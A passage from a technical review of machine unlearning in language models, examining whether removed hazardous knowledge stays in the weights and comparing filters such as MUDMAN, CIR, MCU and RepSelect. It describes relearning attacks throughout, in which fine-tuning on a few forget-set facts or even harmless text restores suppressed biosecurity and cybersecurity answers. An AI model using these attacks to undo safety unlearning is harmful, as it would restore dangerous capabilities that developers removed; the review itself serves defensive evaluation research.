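Cosine RMU was the best method at removing dangerous knowledge from three of the four models, but it ruined Llama, and adaptive RMU ruined Mistral. Ordinary RMU had a clear benefit only on Mistral, which is from the same family as Zephyr. Its strong results on Zephyr therefore seem a poor guide to how well it will work on other models without careful tuning.

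The toxicity objective improved the score for all four models, though only slightly for three of them. Sondej and Yang also expect tendencies to need different treatment from facts, because the representations behind tendencies are common across texts, while those behind a single fact are rare. But the number of layers the loss is applied to may matter as much as the choice of direction. When Atil and colleagues applied the toxicity loss to only one or two layers of Llama, toxicity stayed close to its original level.

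## Whether suppressed knowledge stays in the weights

Researchers have made models fail hazardous questions by penalising the correct answer, by training towards a replacement answer and by disturbing activations. These failures don't show whether the model still stores the knowledge. Deeb and Roger designed a test for this, and other researchers have retrained unlearned models on small samples of the forget set or on harmless text. In most of these experiments, much of the suppressed knowledge came back. The main exceptions involve facts that the model learned through fine-tuning, which is a problem for benchmarks such as TOFU that contain only such facts.

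### A test built on independent facts

Under Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, the weights must carry no information about the answer. Checking this directly would be far too expensive. For the founding year of the World Health Organization, for example, a developer would have to pretrain many copies of a model, some on data giving one year and the rest on data giving another, then unlearn the date from all of them and test whether anyone could tell the two groups apart.

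In place of that experiment, Deeb and Roger collect facts that the model knows and that can't be inferred from one another. For example, knowing the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain doesn't help anyone work out the year Pac-Man came out. They apply unlearning to all the facts, then retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. Retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold such answers, but it can't teach the model the test facts.

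They ran the test on Llama 3 8B with four datasets of 785 questions each.

| Dataset | Facts to unlearn | Where the model learned them | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Exam questions from five groups of subjects | Pretraining | Five other groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biosecurity and cybersecurity questions | Pretraining | Educational web text |
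| Random Birthdays | Random names with random birth years | Fine-tuning | MMLU subjects |

The original WMDP was unsuitable because many of its questions draw on the same information. Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, leaving 785 of the 3,260 questions.

The researchers tried gradient difference, RMU and a method called random incorrect answer, which fine-tunes the model on a false statement for each wrong option. For unlearning, they used plain statements that GPT-4o had written from the questions. They retrained and tested the model on the multiple-choice versions, so a method couldn't succeed just by making the model worse at one question format. They also set the strength of each method so that the model lost at most 5% of its original accuracy on the retain set.

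Their measure of the result is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies taken on the test facts. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's accuracy to 30% and retraining raises it to 57.2%, while the original model scores 65% after the same retraining. The recovery rate is 57.2/65, or 88%.

A model that had lost everything would still score about 25% by guessing, so its recovery rate in this example would be 38%, not zero. If 25 points are subtracted from both accuracies, the rate of 88% becomes 32.2/40, or about 80%. The loss looks larger again in bits. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a model that answers four-option questions with accuracy a has at least

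2 − h(a) − (1 − a) × log₂ 3

bits of information about each answer, where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). This gives 0.51 bits at 65% accuracy and 0.34 at 57.2%. So a recovery rate of 88% is compatible with some real loss of information, but it also means that most of the knowledge was still there.

For the three datasets of pretrained facts, every recovery rate was above 88%. Sampling error on each accuracy was at most about 5.5 percentage points, too small to change the conclusion. Deeb and Roger also retrained the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues released, and it regained most of its lost accuracy.

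Deeb and Roger repeated the test with limits of 10% and 30% and with no limit, in case the 5% limit had made the methods less effective. On the Years dataset, they made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy on the unlearned dates was still high after retraining, so RMU had evidently damaged the model without removing that knowledge. Retraining often restored the facts even when the unlearning had used no retain loss.

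### Why the birthdays were different

The first version of the study reported recovery of at least 88% on all four datasets. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names in Random Birthdays, and Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared several times with different birth years. They corrected the dataset and reran the tests. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and random incorrect answer were below 35%.

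That is close to no recovery. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best accuracy on the test facts was 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly every birthday, complete removal would therefore give a recovery rate of around 31%.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. The stage at which the model learned the facts seems a better explanation than the randomness of the birthdays, which forces the model to memorise each one in isolation. The exact year of a historical event is nearly as isolated, yet those dates came back about as readily as the answers to the exam questions. A single fine-tuned dataset can't settle this, but mixing invented birthdays into a pretraining corpus would separate the effect of training stage from that of randomness.

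Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared the unlearning of fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge more directly, using models that take images as well as text. They paired real faces with invented people and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and fine-tuned the models on the invented material. Under NPO with identical settings, performance on the fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within the first epoch, while performance on the pretrained knowledge fell much more slowly.

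They also prove a result about the cost. For fine-tuned knowledge, a solution with no damage to other knowledge always exists, because the developer could go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge, the damage is at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

where γ is the required drop in the model's score on the unwanted knowledge, and K, μ and ε₀ are constants defined by the proof's assumptions. The bound is positive only if γ exceeds 2Kε₀/μ, and beyond that it grows roughly with the square of γ. The proof shows that a harmless solution exists for fine-tuned facts, which doesn't mean that an unlearning method will find it. Nor did Chew and colleagues test relearning here, so their results concern how easily a method suppresses knowledge and not how well the suppression lasts.

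In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) reran Deeb and Roger's test on two models and got less clear-cut results. Before unlearning, Llama 3 8B scored 99.3% on the birthdays and 63.2% on the Years dataset, and Zephyr 7B scored 96.1% and 56.3%.

| Model and method | Birthdays, unlearned | Birthdays, retrained | Years, unlearned | Years, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 64.9% | 80.2% | 25.9% | 68.3% |
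| Llama, RMU | 36.3% | 88.5% | 24.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama, random incorrect answer | 61.7% | 73.8% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Zephyr, gradient difference | 32.5% | 46.5% | 26.0% | 58.9% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 46.5% | 54.1% | 20.9% | 59.5% |
| Zephyr, random incorrect answer | 35.7% | 47.5% | 24.1% | 58.9% |

The Zephyr results fit the revised finding, since retraining recovered all of the accuracy on historical dates but only about half of the accuracy on birthdays. On Llama, retraining recovered much more of the birthday accuracy. Two of the three Llama results are weak evidence, because those methods had left accuracy above 60% and so had not properly suppressed the birthdays. But plain gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 23.5%, and retraining raised it to 87.2%. Fine-tuned facts are therefore not always easy to remove.

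On the Years dataset, retrained models often scored higher than the original model did before unlearning, probably because retraining also gives practice with the questions. The recovery rate accounts for this, but Guo and colleagues instead report the gain in accuracy from retraining, which can mislead. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that such gains are hard to compare between methods that start from different accuracies. When Llama was tested on birthdays, Guo and colleagues' method and NPO both gained 7.0 points, but their method ended at 43.9% and NPO at 78.3%.

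Good results on TOFU therefore deserve less trust than bad ones. A method that keeps the invented authors suppressed may only have reversed some recent fine-tuning, and might do much worse on facts about pathogens that appeared throughout pretraining. Bad results are more trustworthy because TOFU is probably the easier task.

### Relearning from harmless text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, gave the attacker much less than the large share of the forget set that Deeb and Roger's attacker has. In one experiment, they unlearned hazardous texts from Zephyr 7B, then fine-tuned it on general paragraphs based on public articles, checking that none directly answered a test question. GPT-4 graded the model's written answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10. In another, they made Llama 2 7B memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, unlearned the excerpt, and fine-tuned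 the model on generated facts about the main characters. They then scored how closely its continuations of 15 passages matched the original text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | WMDP answers, unlearned | WMDP answers, relearned | Harry Potter, unlearned | Harry Potter, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.20 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 | 6.13 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
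| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

The original models scored 5.92 and 0.84. Harmless text therefore restored most or all of the hazardous answers and much of the novel's exact wording. The novel is also a second example of fine-tuned material being recovered.

RMU was a partial exception. Hu and colleagues could easily restore the model's multiple-choice answers after RMU, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences properly. Relearning also had limits on the TOFU benchmark, where they tried to recover book titles that were missing from the relearning text. They succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but recovery became harder the longer the unlearning had lasted.

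Their explanation is that a forget loss lowers the probability of each token given the tokens before it, but leaves the associations between tokens in place. They tested this with lists of common first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", so it never saw "Mark" follow. If the pair had originally occurred seven times, the model produced it in 8% of tests after 7 training steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. If the pair had occurred only once, the model never produced it again. On this account, strongly associated facts are the easiest to restore, because relearning one part makes the rest likely again.

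The content of the relearning text may matter less than its form. In an earlier benchmark, text on a closer topic restored more knowledge, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the relearning sets differed in size, so some models had trained for more steps than others. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage disappeared. Even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as descriptions of the character did. This is hard to explain by association with the forgotten topic, but it fits the view that unlearning works partly by causing general damage, which almost any further training repairs.

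Yoon and colleagues then used TOFU to test whether relearning depends on the topic of the retraining questions or on their form. They made Llama 2 7B forget ten authors and tested whether it could give their full names. They retrained some models on other questions about the same authors, and some on questions asking for the full names of different authors. When the model had unlearned through 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored none of the forgotten names, even though the names appeared in them. The name questions about different authors restored the forgotten names after a few updates.

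Yoon and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning, and they report that this makes forgetting faster and more durable.

### Retraining on a handful of facts

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, used FaithUn, a benchmark of 664 questions about 200 celebrities whom models know from pretraining. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models to unlearn 5% of the questions. They then retrained the models either on 10% or 30% of the forgotten questions, testing them on the rest, or on 1,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten questions after retraining.

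| Method | Llama 3.2, 10% | Llama 3.2, 30% | Llama 3.2, Alpaca | Qwen 2.5, 10% | Qwen 2.5, 30% | Qwen 2.5, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 73% | 17% | 53% | 67% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 55% | 33% | 28% | 43% | 23% |
| Preference for refusals | 32% | 47% | 15% | 48% | 59% | 36% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 19% | 23% | 48% | 18% |
| RMU | 53% | 76% | 14% | 42% | 47% | 24% |
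| SSIUU | 15% | 14% | 13% | 5% | 29% | 13% |

The SSIUU paper estimated how much each neuron contributes to an answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by the derivative of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. With the usual methods, unlearning strengthened the negative contributions more than it weakened the positive ones, so the neurons that supported the answer still did so, while others had started to work against them. This is the paper's explanation for why knowledge returns. SSIUU therefore adds a penalty to the gradient difference loss to discourage this growth in negative contributions.

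The retraining results need careful reading because they rest on only about 20 questions, each counting for about five percentage points. Each question had three options, and unlearning stopped once accuracy had fallen to a third, the level of chance. Yang and colleagues then kept only the questions that the model got wrong, so every method starts at 0%. This left roughly 22 of about 33 forgotten questions, and about 20 after some went into the 10% retraining set.

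A model that knew nothing but made new guesses would rise from 0% to about 33%. Yang and colleagues conclude that ordinary instructions restored knowledge in most of the unlearned models, but only Qwen unlearned with gradient ascent, at 64%, is clearly above that level. The retraining results are stronger. The Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent and RMU scored well above guessing after retraining on just two or three forgotten questions.

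Very low scores are also ambiguous. SSIUU's 5% on Qwen is far below chance, which can happen if the model keeps giving the same wrong answers. The score is useful evidence that retraining barely changed the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

They also made Llama 3.2 unlearn 40 TOFU questions, then retrained it on 10% of them. Overlap with the original answers rose from 14% to 88% after RMU, but only from 19% to 45% after gradient difference. The two methods differed in the same way on the corrected birthdays, so the difference is less likely to be a quirk of one dataset.

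### From recovery to storage

If a fact comes back after retraining, it must have come from the weights, the retraining data or a good guess. The better an experiment rules out the last two, the stronger its evidence that the fact stayed in the weights.

The retraining data are a concern on TOFU. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* describes an experiment with Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. Fine-tuning it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the authors in TOFU significantly improved its performance on questions about other authors, whom it had never encountered. The questions must share patterns that help a model pick the right option.

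Dividing by the original model's accuracy doesn't correct for this. If such patterns alone take a model to 40% accuracy and the original scores 80%, the recovery rate is 50% even if the weights store none of the facts. The proper control is to give the same retraining to a model that never knew the facts, as Deeb and Roger did for the birthdays. That is possible for invented facts, but hardly for facts learned in pretraining, because every capable model has been trained on them.

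For pretrained facts, the case that suppressed knowledge stays in the weights depends on choosing questions whose answers retraining can't teach. The Years dataset does this best because its wrong options can be as close as two years from the right one, so neither the format nor general knowledge of history should help much. WMDP-Deduped is weaker. Deeb and Roger checked by hand that the most similar remaining questions concerned different facts, but a model might still reason its way to some answers. Barez and colleagues warn about such reconstruction, which the test would count as recovery. An attacker would benefit either way, but a developer would need a different remedy for reconstruction, since a better loss on the forget set can't stop a model from working out an answer from facts it was meant to keep.

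Hu and colleagues' evidence from hazardous answers has a similar weakness. After relearning, Zephyr scored 6.2, above its score of 5.92 before unlearning. Some of the improvement probably came from the new text, or from answering in a style that GPT-4 preferred. The Harry Potter passages are better evidence, because facts about the characters can't teach a model the exact wording of a novel. A few examples can't teach a model a whole field either. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* cites earlier work in which relearning on five samples from the retain set raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

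The attacker's gain from the stored knowledge is less certain. In the same paper, relearning restored more accuracy on those questions when the model chose a letter than when the researchers compared the probabilities of the written answers, especially after NPO. Deeb and Roger also retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. This doesn't undermine the evidence that the knowledge is stored, because a model can't reliably pick the right year without some information about it. But the model may be able to pick an answer from a list that it still can't produce unaided.

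A failed attack proves less than a successful one. Deeb and Roger judge unlearning by accuracy on the test facts under the strongest possible attack, but any experiment tries only a few attacks. They expect their test to miss knowledge if each fact is hidden in a different part of the network, because recovering some facts would not help recover the others.

To see how sensitive the test is, the researchers built a model that was certain to still contain the knowledge it had unlearned. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of those birthdays by training only the second half, with the remaining birthdays as the retain set. The first half therefore still contained all the birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays but was still 82% on the others, so the unlearning had suppressed particular people's birthdays and not birthdays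 in general. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

The test can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, at least in this artificial case. This makes removal the most likely explanation for the low recovery rates for birthdays after gradient difference and random incorrect answer, where the retrained models did about as well as one that had never learned the birthdays. A different attack could still recover them.

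## The case for restricting which updates are made

If retraining on some facts brings back others, ordinary unlearning must change something that is easy to undo. Some researchers blame the update, the change that each training step makes to the weights, more than the loss. A forget loss falls whenever the answer becomes less likely, and training can make it less likely by damaging general representations, patterns of activation that the model also uses for many harmless purposes. Later fine-tuning uses the same patterns, so it repairs them, and the answer returns. These researchers therefore filter each update before applying it, which they can do with almost any loss.

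### Damage to shared representations

Sondej and Yang use the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" to illustrate the problem. A model can stop completing it correctly by losing either the link between France and Paris or the meaning of "capital". They calculated the update that would make a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model unlearn this sentence and compared it with the updates for other sentences. Its cosine similarity to the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 84%. To a first approximation, unlearning the French fact weakens the Spanish one 84% as strongly.

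When the fact about France was written in German, the similarity was only 54%, and in Russian it was 16%. Unrelated facts had a similarity of around 8%. An unfiltered update would therefore affect the English sentence about Spain more than it would affect a German sentence about France. These figures compare updates for very short sentences, so they indicate where damage is likely but don't measure how much accuracy a model would lose in a real unlearning run.

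In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested more directly whether sharing causes damage. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. For a varying part of the training, they let biology articles update only a small set of weights, which made the models represent biology more separately from other subjects. They then unlearned biology from all six. For the same rise in loss on biology text, the most separated models lost only about a quarter as much performance on other text under WGA and RMU. Under a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the advantage was 1.3-fold and within the margin of error.

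The unusual training may have changed the models in other ways, but the data and unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the experiment is good evidence that shared representations cause disruption. It did not include relearning and therefore does not show whether this disruption also makes unlearning easy to reverse.

Training on "Lorem ipsum" filler restored answers about Harry Potter, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the model. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, similarly raised the accuracy of five of six unlearned models on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. But only 40–47% of the recovered answers looked genuine. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or broken text, so the multiple-choice scores overstated how much knowledge had returned.

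### Masking weight by weight

The simplest filter is applied to each weight separately. Sondej and colleagues call it disruption masking and made it the core of MUDMAN (Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking And Normalization). For each weight, they compute the gradients of the unlearning loss and the retain loss, and set the update to zero unless the two gradients have the same sign. Training moves each weight against its gradient, so when the signs match, the step should lower both losses.

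| Weight | Unlearning gradient | Retain gradient | Same sign? | Gradient after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | −3 | 2 | No | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | No | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | Yes | −2 |

For a small step, a loss falls by roughly the step size times the dot product of its gradient and the applied gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the unmasked update lowers the unlearning loss by 0.18 but raises the retain loss by 0.06. The masked update lowers the unlearning loss by only 0.08 but also lowers the retain loss by 0.04.

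Masking discards the largest unlearning gradient in this example, giving up some unlearning for a margin of safety. A-GEM, a method from continual learning, instead subtracts just enough of the retain gradient to leave the retain loss unchanged. In the example, this would still lower the unlearning loss by 0.16. But it relies on harmful changes to some weights cancelling helpful changes to others, and they may not cancel on texts outside the retain batch.

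MUDMAN compares signs with a running average of retain gradients over recent batches, so that one unusual batch doesn't determine which weights are updated. A weight that helps in some contexts and harms in others can still appear neutral, because its gradients cancel out in the average. Sondej and colleagues tried summing the absolute values of the retain gradients instead, which would catch such weights, but this worked less well.

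The method has two other parts. Normalization divides the unlearning gradient by its overall size, because gradients shrink late in unlearning, which slows progress. In a test on a 14-million-parameter model, normalization raised the post-relearning loss on the forget set from 4.8 to 8.5. Meta-learning computes the unlearning gradient on a copy of the model that has just been trained on the forget set, so that training can act on knowledge that is no longer active in the main model.

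To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one by one. They used three models, the largest with 1 billion parameters, and two forget sets, Python code and texts on molecular biology. Removing masking made relearning easier by far the most. Removing normalization or meta-learning usually made it easier too, but in a few cases made no clear difference. All three parts helped on WMDP's biosecurity questions. Without any unlearning, the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 43.5% on those questions after the same relearning.

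Sondej and colleagues report a 40% gain for MUDMAN over TAR, an earlier method based on meta-learning. But they adapted TAR to their own training loop and left out its first stage, which adds noise to the model's representations, so the figure doesn't compare MUDMAN with TAR as published. The relearning was also brief, with 240 forward and backward passes on WMDP, half as many as the unlearning. The attacker retrained the model on the same kind of text that it had unlearned, which tests how quickly knowledge returns but gives little evidence of whether the knowledge had remained in the model. Sondej and colleagues recommend Deeb and Roger's test for that.

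Their account of which weights to train raises a similar doubt. MUDMAN worked best when it changed only the first matrices of the MLP blocks, which control whether a neuron is active. The researchers suggest that once a neuron is inactive, training can no longer update the weights into or out of it, which blocks relearning. If so, the outgoing weights still contain the information, and the method would be suppressing the knowledge in a way that is unusually hard to reverse rather than removing it.

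### Projecting out common representations

Masking individual weights does not prevent all damage, because the retain gradient never exactly matches the actual damage. Sondej and Yang examined this with the capitals example. They used the fact about Italy to predict which parts of the French update would harm the Spanish fact, and removed those parts. The remaining harm, relative to the useful effect on the rephrased sentence "France's capital is Paris", was 33% when they masked individual weights and 5% when they masked whole rows and columns of the weight matrix.

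Whole rows and columns matter because of how training forms an update. For each token, it multiplies the gradient g at a module's output by the activation a at its input:

update = −learning rate × sum over tokens of g aᵀ

A representation that appears in most activations therefore marks the same columns every time, and one that appears in most gradients marks the same rows. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, or CIR, cleans both vectors before multiplying them:

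1. Run the forget texts through the model, and record the activations entering each MLP module and the gradients arriving at its output.
2. Compute the mean of each set of vectors and its principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most.
3. Subtract from each vector its part along the mean, and then its part along the largest principal components (24 for activations and 36 for gradients).
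4. Multiply the cleaned gradients by the cleaned activations to form the update.
5. Recompute the components after every pass through the forget set, since they drift as the weights change.

In symbols, with m the mean scaled to length 1 and v₁ to v_k the principal components, the third step is

a′ = a − (a·m) m

clean a = a′ − sum over i of (a′·vᵢ) vᵢ

Suppose an activation has three coordinates, where the first represents "a question about a capital", the second France and the third Spain. The sentence about France gives (3, 1, 0) and the one about Spain gives (3, 0, 1). An update built from the France activation changes the module's output on any sentence in proportion to the dot product of that activation and the sentence's own, which is 10 for the France sentence and 9 for the Spain one. After CIR removes the first coordinate from the update, the products are 1 and 0. The update no longer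 affects the Spain sentence, but its effect on the France sentence is also a tenth as large, so training needs larger steps to achieve the same forgetting.

CIR is based on the assumption that whatever many texts share is irrelevant to the particular facts. Sondej and Yang got the best results by computing the components on the forget set, though they could have used any dataset. Using the forget set also saves computation because training already has to process those texts. The number of components hardly mattered between 12 and 48.

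### The 0.1% limit

Sondej and Yang also looked for a link between damage and durability. In 50 runs with different versions of CIR, they unlearned cybersecurity facts from Llama 3.1 8B and split each run at the point where the retain loss had risen by 0.1%. The forgetting achieved before that point survived a fine-tuning attack, while later forgetting was usually reversible, though in some runs part of it survived too.

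They offer this as an explanation for the high recovery rates in Deeb and Roger's study, which allowed 5% disruption. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because the 5% applied to accuracy, which can stay the same while the loss rises. Late forgetting may also differ from early forgetting in other ways, for example because accuracy that is already near chance has little further to fall. However, Sondej and Yang found that the probability of the model generating the harmful answer was still going down, so unlearning had not finished.

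For the main comparison, the researchers kept only the WMDP-Deduped questions with answers shorter than 60 characters that Llama 3.1 8B could answer at least as well as chance. This left 144 questions on biosecurity and 203 on cybersecurity. They set aside a fifth of these for developing the method and wrote three short sentences per question as the forget set. They ran CIR with the loss that breaks MLP outputs and stopped when the loss on general Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They then ran Deeb and Roger's test, retraining the model for 100 epochs on four fifths of the facts.

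When they held gradient difference and circuit breakers to the same 0.1% limit, neither lowered accuracy after the attack by more than 1 percentage point, so they raised the limit for these baselines to 3%. Even so, they report that CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the better baseline on biosecurity and 30 times as much on cybersecurity.

The multiples are so large because the baselines' reductions were close to zero. If CIR lowers accuracy by 34 points, an 80-fold advantage means the baseline lowered it by about 0.4 points, and a chance difference of another 0.4 points would have halved the ratio. In another version of the abstract, Sondej and Yang give the advantages as 30-fold and 6-fold. Absolute accuracies are more informative, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports them for the same model and questions. The last column gives the rise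 in loss on Wikipedia text for the biosecurity and cybersecurity runs.

| Method | Biosecurity, unlearned | Biosecurity, retrained | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained | Rise in general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 57.6% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 29.0% | 69.0% | 25.1% | 57.0% | 53%, 50% |
| NPO | 25.9% | 66.7% | 23.9% | 57.1% | 42%, 58% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 30%, 21% |
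| MLP breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 36%, 13% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

By these figures, CIR's reduction is about 2.4 times RMU's on biosecurity and 7 times on cybersecurity. Both ratios are far below 80, but CIR barely harmed the model, whereas RMU lowered its MMLU score by 20 points in the biosecurity run. On biosecurity, the retrained CIR model scored within 5 points of guessing, and no loss used without a filter came close to that.

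However, the test sets were tiny. Sondej and Yang held out 112 biosecurity questions and tested on a fifth of them, or about 22, so each question was worth more than 4 percentage points. Short answers probably also suit CIR, because they can be cleanly separated from the harmless words around them.

On cybersecurity, the attack recovered a good deal of accuracy. Sondej and Yang suspect that some questions are easy to guess, because the correct option was the longest in 52% of the questions where the attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the others. But those groups contained only 21 and 7 questions, so the 14% represents a single question.

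### Dominant and minor components

Sondej and Yang argued from experiments that damage to shared representations is easy to repair. The later paper, from May 2026, tries to explain why. It takes the principal components of Llama 3.1 8B's MLP activations on the forget set and measures how much unlearning changed the activations along each component, and how much of that change relearning reversed. After gradient ascent, most of the change lay along the few components with the largest variance, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of it. Changes along the minor components were smaller but more resistant to relearning. NPO, RMU and MLP breaking showed the same pattern.

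The paper derives both results from a simplified model of training. The squared change that unlearning makes along a component is roughly proportional to σ², the variance of the original activations along it. The share of the change that relearning reverses is about

1 − e^(−c σ² T)

where T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose an attacker trains long enough to reverse 95% of the change along a dominant component, so that cσ²T is 3. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is 0.03 and the attacker has reversed only 3%.

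By this formula, changes along minor components are slow to reverse but not permanent, since a hundred times as many steps would bring the second component to 95% too. The paper therefore also argues that minor components mostly encode details specific to a single text, so when an attacker retrains on other facts, the gradients along these components point in different directions and average out. This doesn't protect against an attacker who retrains on the missing facts, but such an attacker already has them.

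The derivation assumes that activations respond linearly to small changes in the weights, that the attacker's texts share their dominant components with the forget set, and that relearning moves activations back towards their original values. It offers an explanation for why recovery is fast in some directions, but does not guarantee that recovery will fail in others.

The proposed remedy, Minor Component Unlearning or MCU, changes the loss as well as the update. Applied to the MLP-breaking loss, it becomes

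loss = max(0, P(m(x))·P(m₀(x))) / ‖P(m₀(x))‖²

where m(x) and m₀(x) are the current and original MLP outputs and P removes the mean direction and the largest principal components. CIR filters an update after the loss has asked for it. MCU makes the loss indifferent to the dominant directions, so training gains nothing by changing them.

The table shows accuracy after retraining, with the Years dataset of historical dates added. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a different technique for finding solutions where small changes in the weights have little effect.

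| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before unlearning | 64.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% |
| MLP breaking | 58.8% | 55.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP breaking with MCU | 57.5% | 52.0% | 49.5% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 29.7% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and SAM | 31.4% | 28.5% | 36.9% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 26.4% | 31.6% | 30.9% |

Adding the new term to CIR lowered accuracy by another 3 to 9 points. Without CIR, the term lowered it by only 1 to 4 points, less than one would expect if dominant directions in the loss were the main weakness. CIR still accounts for most of the drop in accuracy. CIR with SAM did better than CIR with MCU on cybersecurity but worse on the other two datasets.

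The gain from MCU seems to come specifically from avoiding dominant directions. When the researchers instead removed the same number of middling or random directions from the loss, accuracy on cybersecurity after retraining was around 37%, no better than with CIR alone. The gain also persisted when they compared models with almost the same accuracy after unlearning. After retraining, accuracy was 32.6% with MCU and 38.9% without it on cybersecurity, and 25.4% with MCU and 29.6% without it on biosecurity. Adding MCU to CIR also lowered accuracy after retraining on both WMDP subjects for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B.

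They also tested an attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. With both filters, accuracy on cybersecurity rose only to 28.7%, compared with 35.8% for CIR alone and 58.6% for gradient ascent. The test is useful for checking whether the filters defeat only ordinary fine-tuning, although anyone with a copy of the original model would not need to attack the unlearned one.

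The same experiments cast doubt on 0.1% as a general threshold. On Years, RMU with CIR raised the general loss by 10%, yet retraining restored accuracy only to 37.4%. On cybersecurity, RMU with CIR raised the loss by just 0.6%, and retraining restored accuracy to 50.5%. Where the changes are made seems to matter more than the total damage, which is all that the general loss measures.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, found similar evidence in the weights. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as an attacker would and found that about 34% of the update lay in the top 50 principal components of the forget texts. The share was 33–41% for the usual unlearning methods, so they changed much the same directions as the attack that undoes them. It was 6% for RepSelect, the paper's proposed successor to CIR.

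RepSelect weakens common directions instead of deleting them. It computes the 512 largest components of the weight gradient and divides the part along each one by the ratio of its strength to that of the weakest of the 512, so a component ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its size. It needs only one pass through the forget set and one update. Longer runs suppressed the knowledge more at first but were less resistant to attack.

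### From a few hundred facts to a whole domain

All the strong results so far concern short lists of facts. A developer who wants to remove dangerous biological knowledge would have to cover orders of magnitude more facts, as Sondej and Yang acknowledge. Computation is unlikely to be the obstacle. CIR took about 2.2 seconds per biosecurity fact on one GPU, so a million facts would take less than a month on the same hardware if the time grew in proportion.

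The damage to general performance might also grow as more facts are removed. CIR reached its limit of a 0.1% increase in general loss after removing 112 biosecurity facts. If each further fact did as much harm, removing 10,000 would raise the loss by about 9%. Facts in one field overlap, so the true figure could be much lower, but nobody has measured it. Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on a somewhat larger set of 189 biosecurity and 298 cybersecurity questions, and also leave broader removal to future work.

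Sondej and Yang see the lack of good forget texts as the bottleneck. Existing collections on biology and cybersecurity consist mostly of harmless text, and every harmless sentence in the forget set adds disruption. Sondej and Yang's own sentences each state one fact and little else. Writing enough of these to cover a whole field would take a lot of expert work, and developers could hardly publish the collection, because it would be a concise guide to the knowledge they want to keep from people.

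It is also unclear how many paraphrases of each fact a forget set needs. Yoon and colleagues recommend many, but Sondej and Yang generated 20 sentences per question and found that using more than three made unlearning worse. They attribute this to the lower quality of the later sentences. If that is right, the two findings are compatible, but producing paraphrases that are both varied and clean would take more work.

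### Tendencies such as cruelty

Tendencies such as cruelty are harder to unlearn with CIR, because CIR protects what the training examples have in common, and in a set of cruel replies that is the cruelty itself.

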